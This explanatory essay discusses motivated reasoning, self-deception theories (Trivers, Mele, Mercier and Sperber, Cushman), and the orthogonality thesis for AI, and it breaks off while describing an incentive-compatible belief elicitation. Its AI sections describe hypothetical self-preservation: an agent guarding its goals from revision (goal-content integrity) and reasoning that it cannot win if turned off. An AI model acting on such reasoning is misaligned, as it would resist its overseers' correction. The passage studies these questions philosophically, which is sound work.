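# Motivated reasoning, self-deception and whether intelligence changes goals

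## Whether reasoning serves drives or revises them

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased toward a conclusion the reasoner wants to reach. *Franklin's Autobiography* gives a good-humored example. On Benjamin Franklin's first voyage from Boston, the wind dropped off Block Island and the crew caught cod. Franklin was then a vegetarian. A writer named Tryon had persuaded him that killing a fish was a kind of unprovoked murder, since no fish had ever done anyone an injury that could justify it. But Franklin had once loved fish, and the cod smelled wonderful as it fried. He wavered between principle and inclination until he remembered seeing smaller fish in the stomachs of the cod. If fish ate one another, he reasoned, he could eat them. "So convenient a thing it is to be a reasonable creature," he remarked of the episode. He ate heartily and afterward returned to a vegetable diet only now and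 then.

Franklin's reasoning seems simply to have served his appetite here. But until then Tryon's argument had kept him off a food he loved, so an argument had apparently overridden his appetite. Thrift may have helped, though, since when he later kept a meatless diet for three months with his employer, he admitted that it suited him all the better for being cheap.

The question is whether reasoning only serves what people want or can also change what they want, and what happens as the reasoning gets stronger. Nobody doubts that thinking changes people's plans, but it is disputed whether it can change their final goals, which they pursue for their own sake, or their evolved drives, the lasting motives (for status, safety, sex or the good of kin) that natural selection gave people. Philosophers have argued over this for centuries, and it has more recently become a practical question because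 a well-known argument about the danger of advanced AI depends on the answer.

### Hume and the orthogonality thesis

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his 1739 *Treatise of Human Nature*, David Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act and can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He counted desires and emotions of every sort as passions.

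Hume divides reasoning into two kinds. The first is abstract, like arithmetic, and a merchant adds up his accounts only because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. The second traces causes and effects. It shows a person which things will bring pleasure or pain, but the impulse to act comes from the prospect of that pleasure or pain. Someone who cared about neither the cause nor the effect could learn how they were connected without being moved to act. Only an opposing impulse can resist a passion, and reason supplies no impulse, so it can't hold a passion back either. Hume therefore concludes that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions."

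Hume argued that a passion doesn't represent anything, so it can't be false in the way a belief can. In his view, a passion can be called unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that won't work. Otherwise, it isn't contrary to reason even to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

Hume's view still leaves reasoning with plenty of influence. A man who wants a fruit for its taste stops wanting it when he learns that it tastes bad, and he loses interest in any means once he sees that it won't work. So when people drop a desire after thinking about it, that is evidence against Hume only if they wanted the thing for its own sake. Hume also thought that some passions, among them benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. When someone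 seems to reason his way out of a selfish impulse, a follower of Hume can always answer that a calm passion overcame a violent one, which makes the view hard to test by looking at conduct alone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar separation for artificial minds in *The Superintelligent Will* and named it the orthogonality thesis. He wrote that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ..." meaning that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making paperclips.

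By intelligence, Bostrom means instrumental reasoning, or working out how to achieve a goal one already has. He describes it as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general." *General purpose intelligence*, a paper that argues for his thesis, suggests "efficiency" as a better word. Bostrom borrows an example from Derek Parfit of an imaginary man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would accept agony next Tuesday to avoid the mildest pain on Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner, which is all that Bostrom's argument requires.

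Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis can draw support from Hume but doesn't depend on him. Even if some beliefs motivate people by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. He allows a few exceptions, such as an intelligent mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so doesn't stay intelligent for long. He also points out that the thesis is about which minds are possible, and that human minds form a small, tight cluster among them. It therefore isn't obvious that facts about people, which critics of the thesis brought into the debate, bear on it at all.

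### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, examined an argument that uses the thesis as a premise. They reconstruct it like this:

- Premise 1 (the singularity claim): superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and humans would not be able to control it.
- Premise 2 (the orthogonality thesis): however intelligent an agent is, it could have any goals at all.
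- Conclusion: superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, that is, it might end the human species.

They think each premise is true on some reading of "intelligence", but they object that the two readings differ. People who argue for the singularity claim mean general intelligence, which is everything human intelligence includes but far more of it, while people who argue for the orthogonality thesis mean instrumental intelligence, the skill of reaching a given goal. An argument that changes the meaning of its key word isn't valid, even if its premises are true, so a defender has to use one meaning throughout.

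If the defender picks general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis faces a problem, because general intelligence in people includes the ability to think about their goals. Someone whose parents had brought him up to count sand could ask whether that was worth spending his life on, and stop. A much greater intellect could presumably do the same.

Suppose the defender picks instrumental intelligence. Machines with superhuman instrumental intelligence already exist, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, which threatens nobody because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to consider things outside the game and work out that it could win more often with more computing power, or with all its opponents dead. But a system that can do this decides for itself what is relevant to its problem. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it should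 conclude "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but never "Some things are more important than me winning at Go." They conclude that nobody has yet given a sound argument from superintelligence to existential risk, though they grant that instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.

Much of this rests on the claim that a general intelligence could revise its goals, and Müller and Cannon consider four ways of denying it. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, might be able to but not do so, might reflect but never revise their goals, or might revise them but not act on the new ones. They answer all four by observing that "humans do sometimes reflect on goals, revise goals, and act accordingly." They call this an empirical fact but cite no experiment for it.

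People appear to revise their goals through reasoning when they leave religious orders, abandon careers or stop eating meat. But a person who gives a reason for changing course may have changed because of that reason, or may have wanted to change and found the reason afterwards, as Benjamin Franklin did when he wanted to eat cod despite being a vegetarian. An onlooker will have trouble telling which happened, and often so will the person. It's also unclear whether the goal revised in such cases is a final goal or a means to something the person wanted all along.

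### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) considers the four possibilities in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* and rejects two of them. He argues that a machine unable to reflect on its goals wouldn't be a superintelligence, since humans can do it, and that a machine couldn't revise its goals and then fail to act on them, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever it acts to bring about. He is unsure whether a superintelligence would bother to reflect. People seem to reflect on their lives more than other animals do, which might suggest still more reflection at higher levels of intelligence, but he admits that this is a wild extrapolation and that the answer may depend on the machine's design.

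His main point concerns the remaining possibility, that it would reflect on its goal but not revise it. A superintelligence that wants only to maximize the number of paperclips might be prompted to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To compare the two it needs a standard, and its only standard is its present goal. So it asks which choice will lead to more paperclips, and however long and well it reflects, the answer is nearly always to go on wanting paperclips. Bostrom had made the same point under the name of goal-content integrity. An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change.

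In one of the exceptions Häggström allows, a stronger AI orders the paperclip maximizer to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The stronger AI promises to maintain a heap of 100 quadrillion paperclips if the maximizer obeys, and to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip in reach if it refuses. The maximizer calculates that obeying will result in more paperclips, so even here it adopts the new goal because doing so serves the old one.

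People seem to change their goals without any such threat. Häggström attributes this to "the confusion that comes with the human condition." In his view, people don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, so they try one aim after another until something fits, and are easy for others to influence. Bostrom also thought that people let their goals drift partly because they don't know precisely what those goals are. But confusion doesn't explain one of his examples so well, in which someone who doesn't especially like children decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake.

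In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung, a later defender of the thesis, suggests counting only basic biological drives as final goals in humans. People don't revise their goal to eat or breathe, so in that respect they would be like the paperclip maximizer. He adds that the thesis might hold for AI and fail for people, since there is some reason to think that training fixes an AI system's goals independently of its reasoning.

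Both replies have a weakness. If every apparent change of goal is confusion about some deeper goal, then no change could count as evidence against Häggström's view. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent paperclip maximizer couldn't recognize a worthier goal and switch to it, Häggström answered that a machine which switched would never have been a true paperclip maximizer. He now concedes "a bit of circularity" in that answer. Dung's version is easier to check, but only because it claims less. It is consistent with a hunger striker still having the drive to eat, but it leaves out why she doesn't act on that drive, which is what most people would like to understand.

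Häggström also concedes a larger exception. A superintelligence might give up its goal of making paperclips if there are objective moral truths, if any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and if knowing them would compel it to act on them. He is skeptical that all three claims hold, and philosophers dispute each one. Dung thinks that even the strongest version of the third claim, that a sincere moral judgment always motivates, is not reassuring. On that view, a machine that called killing wrong and kept killing would simply not have made a sincere judgment.

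Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, objects to separating intelligence from values, arguing that intelligence can't work without them. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 500-word answers to a question is a one followed by two thousand zeros, and no computer could rate them all. A thinking system therefore has to ignore nearly all its options without considering them. In living things, evolved preferences do this filtering, as when an animal spits out a bitter berry without calculating whether it's poisonous. Heylighen thinks language models pick up a comparable filter from human writing. This is a fair objection to the idea of a pure calculating engine with one simple goal attached. To refute a thesis about possible minds, however, the filter would have to favor the things humans value, and it's less clear why it would. If evolved preferences help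 determine which thoughts occur to people at all, we should also expect them to slant people's reasoning, rather than leave it independent of what they want.

### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Psychologists' standard account of that slant comes from Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Critics in the 1970s had objected that people might reach flattering conclusions because their existing beliefs made those conclusions plausible, not because they wanted them to be true. Kunda replied by describing how wishes could influence conclusions through ordinary thinking. People with what she calls accuracy goals want to reach a true conclusion, whatever it is, and use the methods that seem most appropriate. Those with directional goals want to reach a particular conclusion, so they use the methods that seem most likely to lead there. They search their memory for facts and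 rules that support it and build a case from them, without noticing that they would have found different facts if they had wanted a different conclusion. Kunda says such people maintain an "illusion of objectivity," a phrase she borrowed from two colleagues.

In some of the experiments Kunda reviewed, researchers led one group of participants to see introversion as desirable and another to see extraversion as desirable. Those in the first group recalled more of their own introverted behavior, and in a further study they recalled it faster. Extraverts who heard good things about introversion rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as considerably more extraverted than the introverts rated themselves. Kunda wrote that people come to believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits." They need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate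 observer, and when they can't build one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

Wanting to be accurate can counteract some biases. Participants who were told they would have to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions, but only if they were told before they saw the evidence. Wanting to be accurate also does little for people who have no better method to use.

Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, still build on Kunda's two kinds of goal, but note that researchers now usually keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which a strong directional goal dominates. Their example is a coffee drinker who hears that a new study has found coffee to be unhealthy. One of the open questions they list is how to tell whether a biased judgment came from a wish or from some other process. The objection from the 1970s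 is therefore still unresolved, and it applies to many experiments.

Rationalization is constructing reasons for a judgment or act that had other causes. Self-deception is acquiring or keeping a false belief, against the evidence, because of a motive. Franklin rationalized his dinner, but he recognized that he had, at least by the time he wrote it down, so he is a poor example of self-deception. It is a separate puzzle why minds that do fool themselves would have evolved by natural selection.

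### What should happen as reasoning improves

If people can believe only what they can justify, getting better at justifying may change what they believe. Researchers can measure people's reasoning ability and how far their conclusions lean toward what they want, and check how the two are related. Such tests are mostly about beliefs, so they bear only indirectly on final goals, and any result is strictly compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim about possible minds. But rival views of what reasoning does for people lead to different predictions.

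Bias toward what one wants may shrink as reasoning ability rises, as one would expect if reasoning has some authority independent of desire. Better reasoners would catch more bad arguments, including their own, and would see sooner when the evidence rules out what they want to believe. Müller and Cannon's account of an intellect that can step back from its aims fits this prediction best, though it concerns goals rather than biased beliefs.

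Greater reasoning ability may instead increase bias. Abler reasoners can find more flaws in an unwelcome study and build a case where weaker ones would have to give up, so reason, in Kunda's phrase, permits more. The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, explains that needs and goals can steer slow, systematic thinking as well as gut reactions, and that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like where it leads. If he is right, thinking harder does not by itself protect against bias. A talent for argument might just make it easier to do what Franklin described, which is to find a reason for whatever one already wants to do.

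Or bias may stay about the same as ability rises, because how strongly a wish sways people is independent of their ability. That would be the nearest human counterpart to Bostrom's two axes. It would also be the hardest result to interpret, since bias would also stay the same if ability made people better at catching bad arguments and about equally better at making them.

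## Evolutionary theories of self-deception and rationalization

An animal that misjudges where food is, or how strong a rival is, will tend to leave fewer offspring than one that judges correctly, so we would expect natural selection to weed out any habit of believing falsehoods. Self-deception looks especially wasteful because self-deceivers usually have the evidence they need to get things right. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers briefly suggested an explanation in his 1976 foreword to Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. If animals often deceive one another, he reasoned, selection will favor those that are good at spotting deceit. It will then also favor deceivers who are unconscious of some of their own motives and so can't reveal them.

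### Trivers's theory

Trivers (2000), in *The Elements of a Scientific Theory of Self-Deception*, points out that an organism living alone would seem to gain little by misrepresenting the world to itself, so most of the benefit has to come from dealings with others. He describes a mind that stores a true and a false version of the same facts, the true one mostly in the unconscious and the false one in consciousness. In his view, the conscious mind is partly "a social front," since other people go mainly by what it produces, such as speech, and so get the false version first.

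In *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, the psychologist William von Hippel and Trivers (2011) later argued that self-deception helps people avoid three problems with conscious lying. Liars' nervousness may show. They have to keep both the truth and the story in mind, which takes mental effort. They can also expect retaliation if they are caught. A man who sincerely believes that the car he is selling is sound shows no signs of lying and has only one story to remember. If the engine fails a week later, he can honestly say that he had no idea, and the buyer may be less angry.

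Trivers thinks this applies to much more than outright lies. A husband and wife may agree that one of them is a long-suffering altruist and the other is hopelessly selfish, but disagree about which is which. Trivers also says that when he can't justify the time and expense of traveling somewhere he wants to go, he sometimes leaps at a chance to go somewhere near it. He doesn't think of the place he wanted to visit all along until he has arrived nearby and it is a short trip away. If anyone had challenged him when he set out, he could have truthfully said that it hadn't crossed his mind.

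Von Hippel and Trivers count many ordinary mental habits as self-deception. They argue that people can mislead themselves in the same ways they mislead others without lying, such as by leaving out an awkward fact or describing it in a flattering way. For example, people can be selective about what they find out. In an American study that Yong, Li and Kanazawa (2021) describe in *Not So Much Rational but Rationalizing*, about two thirds of participants, liberals and conservatives alike, gave up a chance to win extra money to avoid hearing from the other side. People can also interpret what they find in a biased way. They become more skeptical of a medical test when it gives them bad news, but not when it gives someone else the same news.

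Memory can be biased too. Von Hippel and Trivers cite a 1984 experiment by Michael Conway and Michael Ross, in which students took a study-skills course that did not improve their grades. Afterward, the students remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time, which made the course seem effective.

Self-enhancement, or thinking too well of oneself, is the most familiar case. Trivers reports that 80% of American high school seniors rated their leadership ability as above average, and that 94% of professors put themselves in the top half of their profession. Some of this may be unmotivated, because each professor may judge professors by what he or she does well. But von Hippel and Trivers think inflated self-regard serves largely to impress others. People who overrate themselves seem more confident than their ability warrants, and others take that confidence as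 a sign of ability and treat them accordingly.

Other researchers think that self-enhancement benefits people even if it deceives no one else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006, revised 2023) describes several such proposals. Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett argued in 2009 that people who overestimate their chances attempt more and so achieve more. Another idea is that overconfident individuals claim resources that stronger but more cautious rivals don't contest. If proposals like these are enough to explain overconfidence, it isn't evidence for Trivers's theory in particular.

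### When self-deception would pay

A simple model makes it easier to see what Trivers's argument depends on. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose a lie brings a gain G if others believe it and costs L if they catch the liar. They catch a conscious liar with probability d and a self-deceiver with a smaller probability d′. The self-deceiver also pays a cost C for holding a false belief, since he will sometimes act on it. On average, they get:

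- Conscious liar: (1 − d)G − dL
- Self-deceiver: (1 − d′)G − d′L − C

Subtracting one from the other, self-deception pays when

(d − d′)(G + L) > C.

G and L appear together because someone who escapes detection keeps the gain and also avoids the penalty.

Let G = 10, L = 20, C = 3 and d′ = 0.1. The self-deceiver then averages 4. If listeners catch 30% of conscious lies, the conscious liar averages 1, so self-deception works better. If they catch 15%, the conscious liar averages 5.5 and is better off knowing the truth. The two do equally well at 20%. If listeners catch more than a third, the conscious liar loses on average and would do better to keep quiet, while the self-deceiver still averages 4. Self-deception could therefore lead people to make false claims that they would never risk making knowingly.

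The model leaves out the liar's mental effort and assumes that listeners punish a self-deceiver as harshly as a liar. If listeners instead completely forgave sincere mistakes, the self-deceiver would average 6, more than the conscious liar averages even when listeners catch only 15% of lies.

### Objections to Trivers's theory

The psychologist Aldert Vrij objected that hiding the truth from oneself gains very little if people rarely notice lies. In *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive* (2011), he argued that von Hippel and Trivers give no evidence for their view that people are quite good at detecting lies, and that existing research contradicts it. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of many experiments and found that people judged 54% of statements correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Participants recognized 47% of lies but also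 mistook 39% of true statements for lies.

A self-deceiver presumably comes across like someone telling the truth, so his advantage over a conscious liar is roughly the difference between those two rates, or 8 percentage points. In the example above, that advantage would be worth 2.4, less than the 3 he loses by holding the false belief.

Von Hippel and Trivers answer that these experiments make lying look easier than it is. The participants are typically strangers, little depends on the lie, and the listener can't ask questions or check the story later. A man hiding an affair has much more to lose, and his wife knows how he normally talks and has years to notice inconsistencies. Higher stakes also matter in the model. If G and L were ten times as large and C stayed the same, even the 8-point difference would be worth 24. But C might rise too, since false beliefs about important things often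 do the most harm. Their answer is reasonable, but it's hard to test because nobody can count the lies that succeed in everyday life.

In laboratory experiments, listeners detected lies little better than chance. Self-deception can't explain why the liars were so hard to catch, because the experimenters generally told them to lie, so they knew they were lying.

Self-deception may also be more harmful than von Hippel and Trivers allow. In *It takes a thief to catch a thief* (2011), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that people who don't notice their own deceit are likely to become worse at recognizing deceit in others. For example, someone who has never noticed himself inventing a noble motive may be slow to suspect a business partner of doing the same.

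The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further objections. Some critics argue that a person who didn't care whether his statements were true would be just as persuasive and could still remember the facts. Others observe that self-deceivers often deceive only themselves, or cite data in which people found high self-deceivers less trustworthy than low ones. David Dunning and others complained that there was little direct evidence for the theory. Von Hippel has since helped run an experiment on paid persuaders, and he said in Scientific American's *Living a Lie* that the steps Trivers had outlined "all lined up in one study."

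A different sort of rival theory explains self-deception without an audience. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore how bad people feel about deceiving and whether anyone finds self-deceptive talk credible. They propose instead that self-deception is a form of self-signaling, in which people speak and act partly to give themselves evidence of what they are like. For example, a man might tell himself every morning that he loves his job, even though nobody else is listening and he isn't quite convinced. Self-signaling explains the lack of an audience and his remaining doubt more easily than a theory in which he has to believe what he says in order to fool others.

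The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen doubts that self-deception evolved for any purpose. He regards it as a spandrel, a by-product of features that evolved for other reasons. If people can direct their attention, search their memories selectively and feel anxious about bad news, some self-deception may follow whether or not it ever helped anyone reproduce. He also worries that von Hippel and Trivers apply the term to so many phenomena that no single mechanism could produce them all. Eric Funkhouser agrees that the underlying machinery didn't evolve for self-deception, but thinks that deceiving oneself about certain subjects may still have been adaptive.

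### Whether a self-deceiver must know the truth

The objection about breadth leads to an older dispute over what self-deception is. Philosophers traditionally modeled it on lying to someone else. A liar knows the truth and intends to make another person believe the opposite, so self-deceivers would have to know the truth and deliberately make themselves believe the opposite. It is hard to see how anyone could fully and consciously believe both things at once, or fall for a trick they know they are playing on themselves.

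Philosophers who still think that self-deception is intentional usually avoid this problem by dividing the person. Some divide the person over time, so that an earlier self deceives a later one. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is an official who destroys the records of his illegal dealings and forges innocent ones, including diary entries, knowing that he will probably forget doing so. When investigators arrive a year later, he consults the forgeries and sincerely concludes that he did nothing wrong. Others divide the mind into parts, one of which deceives another. But most self-deception doesn't take that much time or preparation, and critics see no independent reason to believe that the mind contains a hidden deceiver.

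Alfred Mele's "deflationary" account doesn't require a person to intend to deceive herself or to know the truth. In his view, she deceives herself if her wishes bias how she treats the evidence, this bias leads her to a false belief, and the evidence she has favors the opposite. Suppose Allison's daughter is having trouble learning, and Allison, who badly wants this to be false, explains away one sign of it after another. She needn't ever have believed that her daughter was struggling. In response to critics, Mele added to his sufficient conditions that the person consciously suspects she may be wrong and mistakenly thinks she reached her belief by careful reflection.

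Critics say that Mele's account has trouble explaining why people deceive themselves about some things they want to be true but not others. Mele answers that it depends on which mistake the person more wants to avoid. Someone who loves a certain chocolate may demand a great deal of evidence before he accepts that its maker exploits farmers. If he works for a fair-trade organization and would lose credibility by eating it, he will demand much less, even though he wants the accusation to be false just as much. The same idea can explain why a jealous husband convinces himself, on thin evidence, that his wife is unfaithful, since he dreads being made a fool of even more than he dreads the affair. Trivers's theory doesn't explain this case so easily, because it isn't obvious whom the husband would be trying to deceive.

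The hardest cases for Mele are people who seem to know the truth they deny. Ellen says she is doing well in biology, but she won't look at her test results, hurries away when her teacher tries to speak to her, and ignores an email about her performance. Some philosophers think her behavior shows that deep down she knows she is failing. Mele replies that suspecting it would be enough to make her behave this way.

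Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim tried to settle the matter by experiment in 1979. They played people recordings of voices and measured how well their skin conducted electricity, which changes with arousal and tends to jump when people hear their own voice. Some participants failed to recognize their own voice, and others claimed that a stranger's voice was theirs. In most of these cases, the skin response still matched the true speaker. According to Trivers, people made to feel bad about themselves started to deny their own voices, and those who felt better about themselves started to hear their own voices in other people's. He takes the results as evidence that the truth is stored outside consciousness. But a jump in skin response shows only that the nervous system reacted differently to the voice. A defender of Mele can say that people can react this way without believing that the voice is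 their own.

Trivers seems to have loosened his position over time. In his 2000 paper, the mind stores true and false versions of the information together. In his 2011 book *The Folly of Fools*, reviewed by the psychologist Kurzban (2012), self-deception requires only that true information be kept from consciousness and, "if held at all," held more or less unconsciously. If the truth is still stored, the person may be able to use it later, which would reduce the harm from the false belief. But Funkhouser objects that stored knowledge could produce telltale signs of its own, which self-deception was supposed to remove. If the truth is gone, it can't produce such signs, but the deceiver suffers the full harm of being wrong.

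The dispute also affects what it means to call a motive hidden. If self-deceivers know the truth at some level, then a man who says he took a job to serve the public might unconsciously know that he took it for the status, and a clever enough experiment could perhaps reveal that knowledge. On Mele's account, he may have no such knowledge. His wish for status influenced how he weighed the reasons, and he never noticed. Evidence that people are biased in their own favor supports Mele's account, but it doesn't support the claim that self-deceivers unconsciously know the truth.

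Trivers's theory suggests that a change in someone's stated goals is weak evidence of a change in their drives. Evolved drives can stay the same while people change their accounts of themselves to suit the audience. Trivers offers himself as an example. For at least forty years, he has unconsciously pocketed other people's pens, matches and lighters, and once he took a Jamaican school principal's keys off the desk between them. He discovers the thefts only later. He knows about the habit but still has it, and it now often works against him, as when he pockets his own chalk during a lecture.

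But he says he almost never takes anything from an empty office. There he sees his hand moving toward a pen, tells himself that this would be stealing, and stops. So reflection does restrain him when he is aware of what he is about to do. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a motive might stay hidden partly because conscious thought could otherwise interfere with it, and not just because other people might notice it.

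### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Trivers explains why people might hold false beliefs, but not what reasoning is for. In *Why do humans reason?*, the cognitive scientists Mercier and Sperber (2011) propose that reasoning evolved to help people devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade. They think the usual view, that reasoning helps people learn the truth and make good decisions, fits badly with the evidence that it often leads to distorted beliefs and poor decisions.

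Mercier and Sperber's case begins with how much people depend on what others tell them. *Why do humans reason?* emphasizes that this dependence leaves people vulnerable to misinformation. A listener who believed everyone would soon be exploited, while one who believed only close friends and family would be safer but would miss a great deal of useful information. Arguments make it possible to do better than either, because a listener can judge a speaker's reasons without having to trust the speaker. In later work, Mercier and Sperber gave reasoning another social use, justifying one's own conduct to others.

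If this is right, people should reason differently about their own arguments than about other people's. Someone trying to persuade gains little from raising points against his own side, so he should mostly produce arguments for what he already thinks, which psychologists call myside bias. He can also be lazy and offer the first passable argument that occurs to him, since the listener will tell him if it isn't good enough. But when he listens to others, he should be demanding, to avoid being misled. He should also be willing to accept a good argument. If listeners never did, the ability to give reasons would have been useless to speakers.

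Benjamin Franklin's decision to eat the cod fits Mercier and Sperber's theory well. He came up with his argument alone, with nobody to challenge it. Tryon, the writer who had turned him against eating fish, might have asked why a cod's behavior should guide a man's morals. The theory also doesn't require Franklin to have deceived himself. A biased argument can persuade others even if the speaker sees the facts accurately, just as a lawyer can present a one-sided case without believing it. In Trivers's theory, the advantage comes from the false belief itself.

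The argumentative theory is mainly about how people defend their aims, and it doesn't explain where those aims come from. Its account of solitary reasoning is close to Hume's view, since people thinking alone will tend to find reasons for what they were already inclined to do. The theory gives argument more influence in groups, so evidence on group reasoning is relevant there. Yet a speaker has to start from something the listener accepts or cares about. For example, a man may close his factory after an argument shows him that it is poisoning a river where his children swim. He has given up a goal, but perhaps because he already loved his children. The theory doesn't rule out a deeper change of goals, but it doesn't explain how one would happen.

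The psychologist Jonathan Evans accepts much of this but objects to the conclusion. *Reasoning is for thinking, not just for arguing* (Evans, 2011) argues that Mercier and Sperber may be right that reasoning first evolved for argument, but if so, humans came to use it for reflective thinking and for decisions with serious consequences. Biologists call such a change of use exaptation. Feathers, for example, may have kept animals warm before they helped any to fly. Evans's point applies to all theories of this kind, because even if reasoning evolved to serve people's drives, it doesn't follow that this is all it can do now.

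### Rationalization as a way of learning

In the theories so far, a made-up reason is useful mainly because of its effect on other people. In *Rationalization is Rational* (2020), the psychologist Fiery Cushman argued that it can also be useful to the person who makes it up. In textbook rational action, people decide what to do based on their beliefs and desires. When they rationalize, they act first, then work out which beliefs and desires would have made the act sensible, and often adopt them.

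Cushman calls rationalizations "useful fictions" because they credit an act to beliefs and desires that didn't produce it, yet can improve later decisions. As Yong and colleagues explain, much of what people do comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which guide behavior without giving reasons for it. These can contain a good deal of information, built up through evolution, personal experience or the experience of a whole society, but conscious reasoning has no direct access to it. By asking what would have made sense of an act, a person can recover some of that information in a form that reasoning can use.

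Suppose a traveler copies the locals, who always soak a certain root for two days before eating it, though nobody can tell her why. She concludes that the raw root must be harmful, and she may well be right. The custom covers only this root, but her new belief might make her careful with similar plants elsewhere.

Desires can change in the same way. Someone who helps a lost stranger because it is the custom where she lives may conclude that she cares about strangers. If she takes this to heart, she may start helping them even when no custom requires it. She might even come to value their welfare for its own sake, which would be a new final goal for her.

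Among these theories, Cushman's leaves the most room for reasoning to change what people want, but not quite in the way Müller and Cannon need. They had in mind people who examine a goal and reject it because they find something wrong with it. In Cushman's theory, the new desire comes from an act that instinct, habit or custom already produced, so the reasoning tends to follow and extend those influences. Someone's explicit goals may change considerably while the evolved drives behind them stay the same.

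The process is also only as good as the behavior it starts from. A man who avoids his new neighbors out of prejudice may explain this to himself by deciding that they are dishonest. This turns a bad instinct into a false belief, which he can use to justify further unkindness. Cushman claims that rationalization helps on the whole, which is compatible with many such failures. To test this claim, researchers would have to find out whether people who rationalize make better decisions afterward. Showing that people rationalize isn't enough, since Trivers would expect that too.

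### The rationalizing animal

Yong and colleagues combine many of these ideas. They suggest that people are better described as rationalizing animals than as rational ones, because they crave a coherent story that fits their beliefs, memories and actions together. Often people rationalize because they don't know the truth and have to infer it from what they already believe. At other times they may know the truth but refuse to accept it, so they look for reasons to keep the opinion they prefer.

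They list six benefits that may have led rationalization to evolve. It helps people make quick sense of a confusing world and learn from the majority, who are often right about things like which plants are safe to eat. The other benefits don't depend on accuracy. Rationalizing helps people follow their group's norms and so avoid bullying or expulsion. It also maintains their optimism and self-esteem, and makes it easier to persist with long-term goals. The last benefit they list is that it helps people deceive others, which is central to Trivers's account.

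Yong and colleagues' boldest claim is that only humans rationalize. Capuchin monkeys that have chosen a red candy over a blue one that seemed equally attractive tend to reject the blue one again when it is paired with a green one, as if they had decided they didn't like blue. Yong and colleagues answer that the monkeys may simply be repeating an earlier choice, as very young children do. They add that occasional rationalization wouldn't make monkeys rationalizing animals, just as standing on two legs at times doesn't make bears bipedal.

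This comparison is somewhat uneven. They explain the monkeys' behavior by the simplest process that would produce it, but are quicker to see rationalization in people because they consider one explanation for so many human habits simpler than several. They admit that the claim is speculative and that few animal studies exist. They also compare their method to "sampling on the dependent variable," which means collecting cases where the effect appears without looking for cases where it doesn't. Van Leeuwen's complaint about Trivers also applies here. Their examples range from false eyewitness memories to religion, and it is doubtful that a single trait explains them all.

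The craving for coherence is still the part of their proposal that matters most for whether reasoning can change goals. If people are uncomfortable when their conduct conflicts with their principles, then pointing out the conflict gives them a motive to resolve it, which they could do by changing their conduct. Hume could accept this, since a craving for coherence would be one more passion, but it would be unusual because people could use an argument to bring it into conflict with any of the others. The craving can also support a person's long-term aims against short-term impulses. Yong and colleagues give the example of two people with the same dull job, where the one who thinks of it as a way to support his family is more likely to persevere.

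But changing one's conduct is usually harder than changing the story one tells about it, and a better story restores coherence just as well. In most of the human cases that Yong and colleagues collect, people change the story. After choosing between two equally attractive things, they come to like the chosen one more and the rejected one less, and after doing badly at something, they blame the circumstances.

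## Experiments on self-deception as an aid to persuasion

If Trivers is right that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others better, people who expect to gain by convincing others of a claim should start to believe it more, even before they try to persuade anyone. Believing it should also make them more convincing. Experimenters can test both predictions, but they need to know what people really believe. Simply asking may not reveal this, because people preparing to boast to others may also boast to the experimenters.

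### Paying for honest answers

Economists deal with this problem by paying people for accuracy. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 60% chance that she did well on a test. An experimenter offers her either a bet that pays €3 if she did or a lottery ticket that pays €3 with a known probability, and asks how high that probability would have to be for her to prefer the ticket. A computer then picks the lottery's probability at random. If that probability is higher than the number Anna gave, she gets the ticket. Otherwise she gets the bet.

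Anna does best by answering 60%. If she says 80% and the computer picks 70%, she is left with a bet she thinks has a 60% chance when she could have had a 70% chance. If she says 40% and the computer picks 50%, she gets the lottery with a 50% chance and gives up a bet she thinks has a 60% chance. This is true whether she likes or dislikes taking risks.

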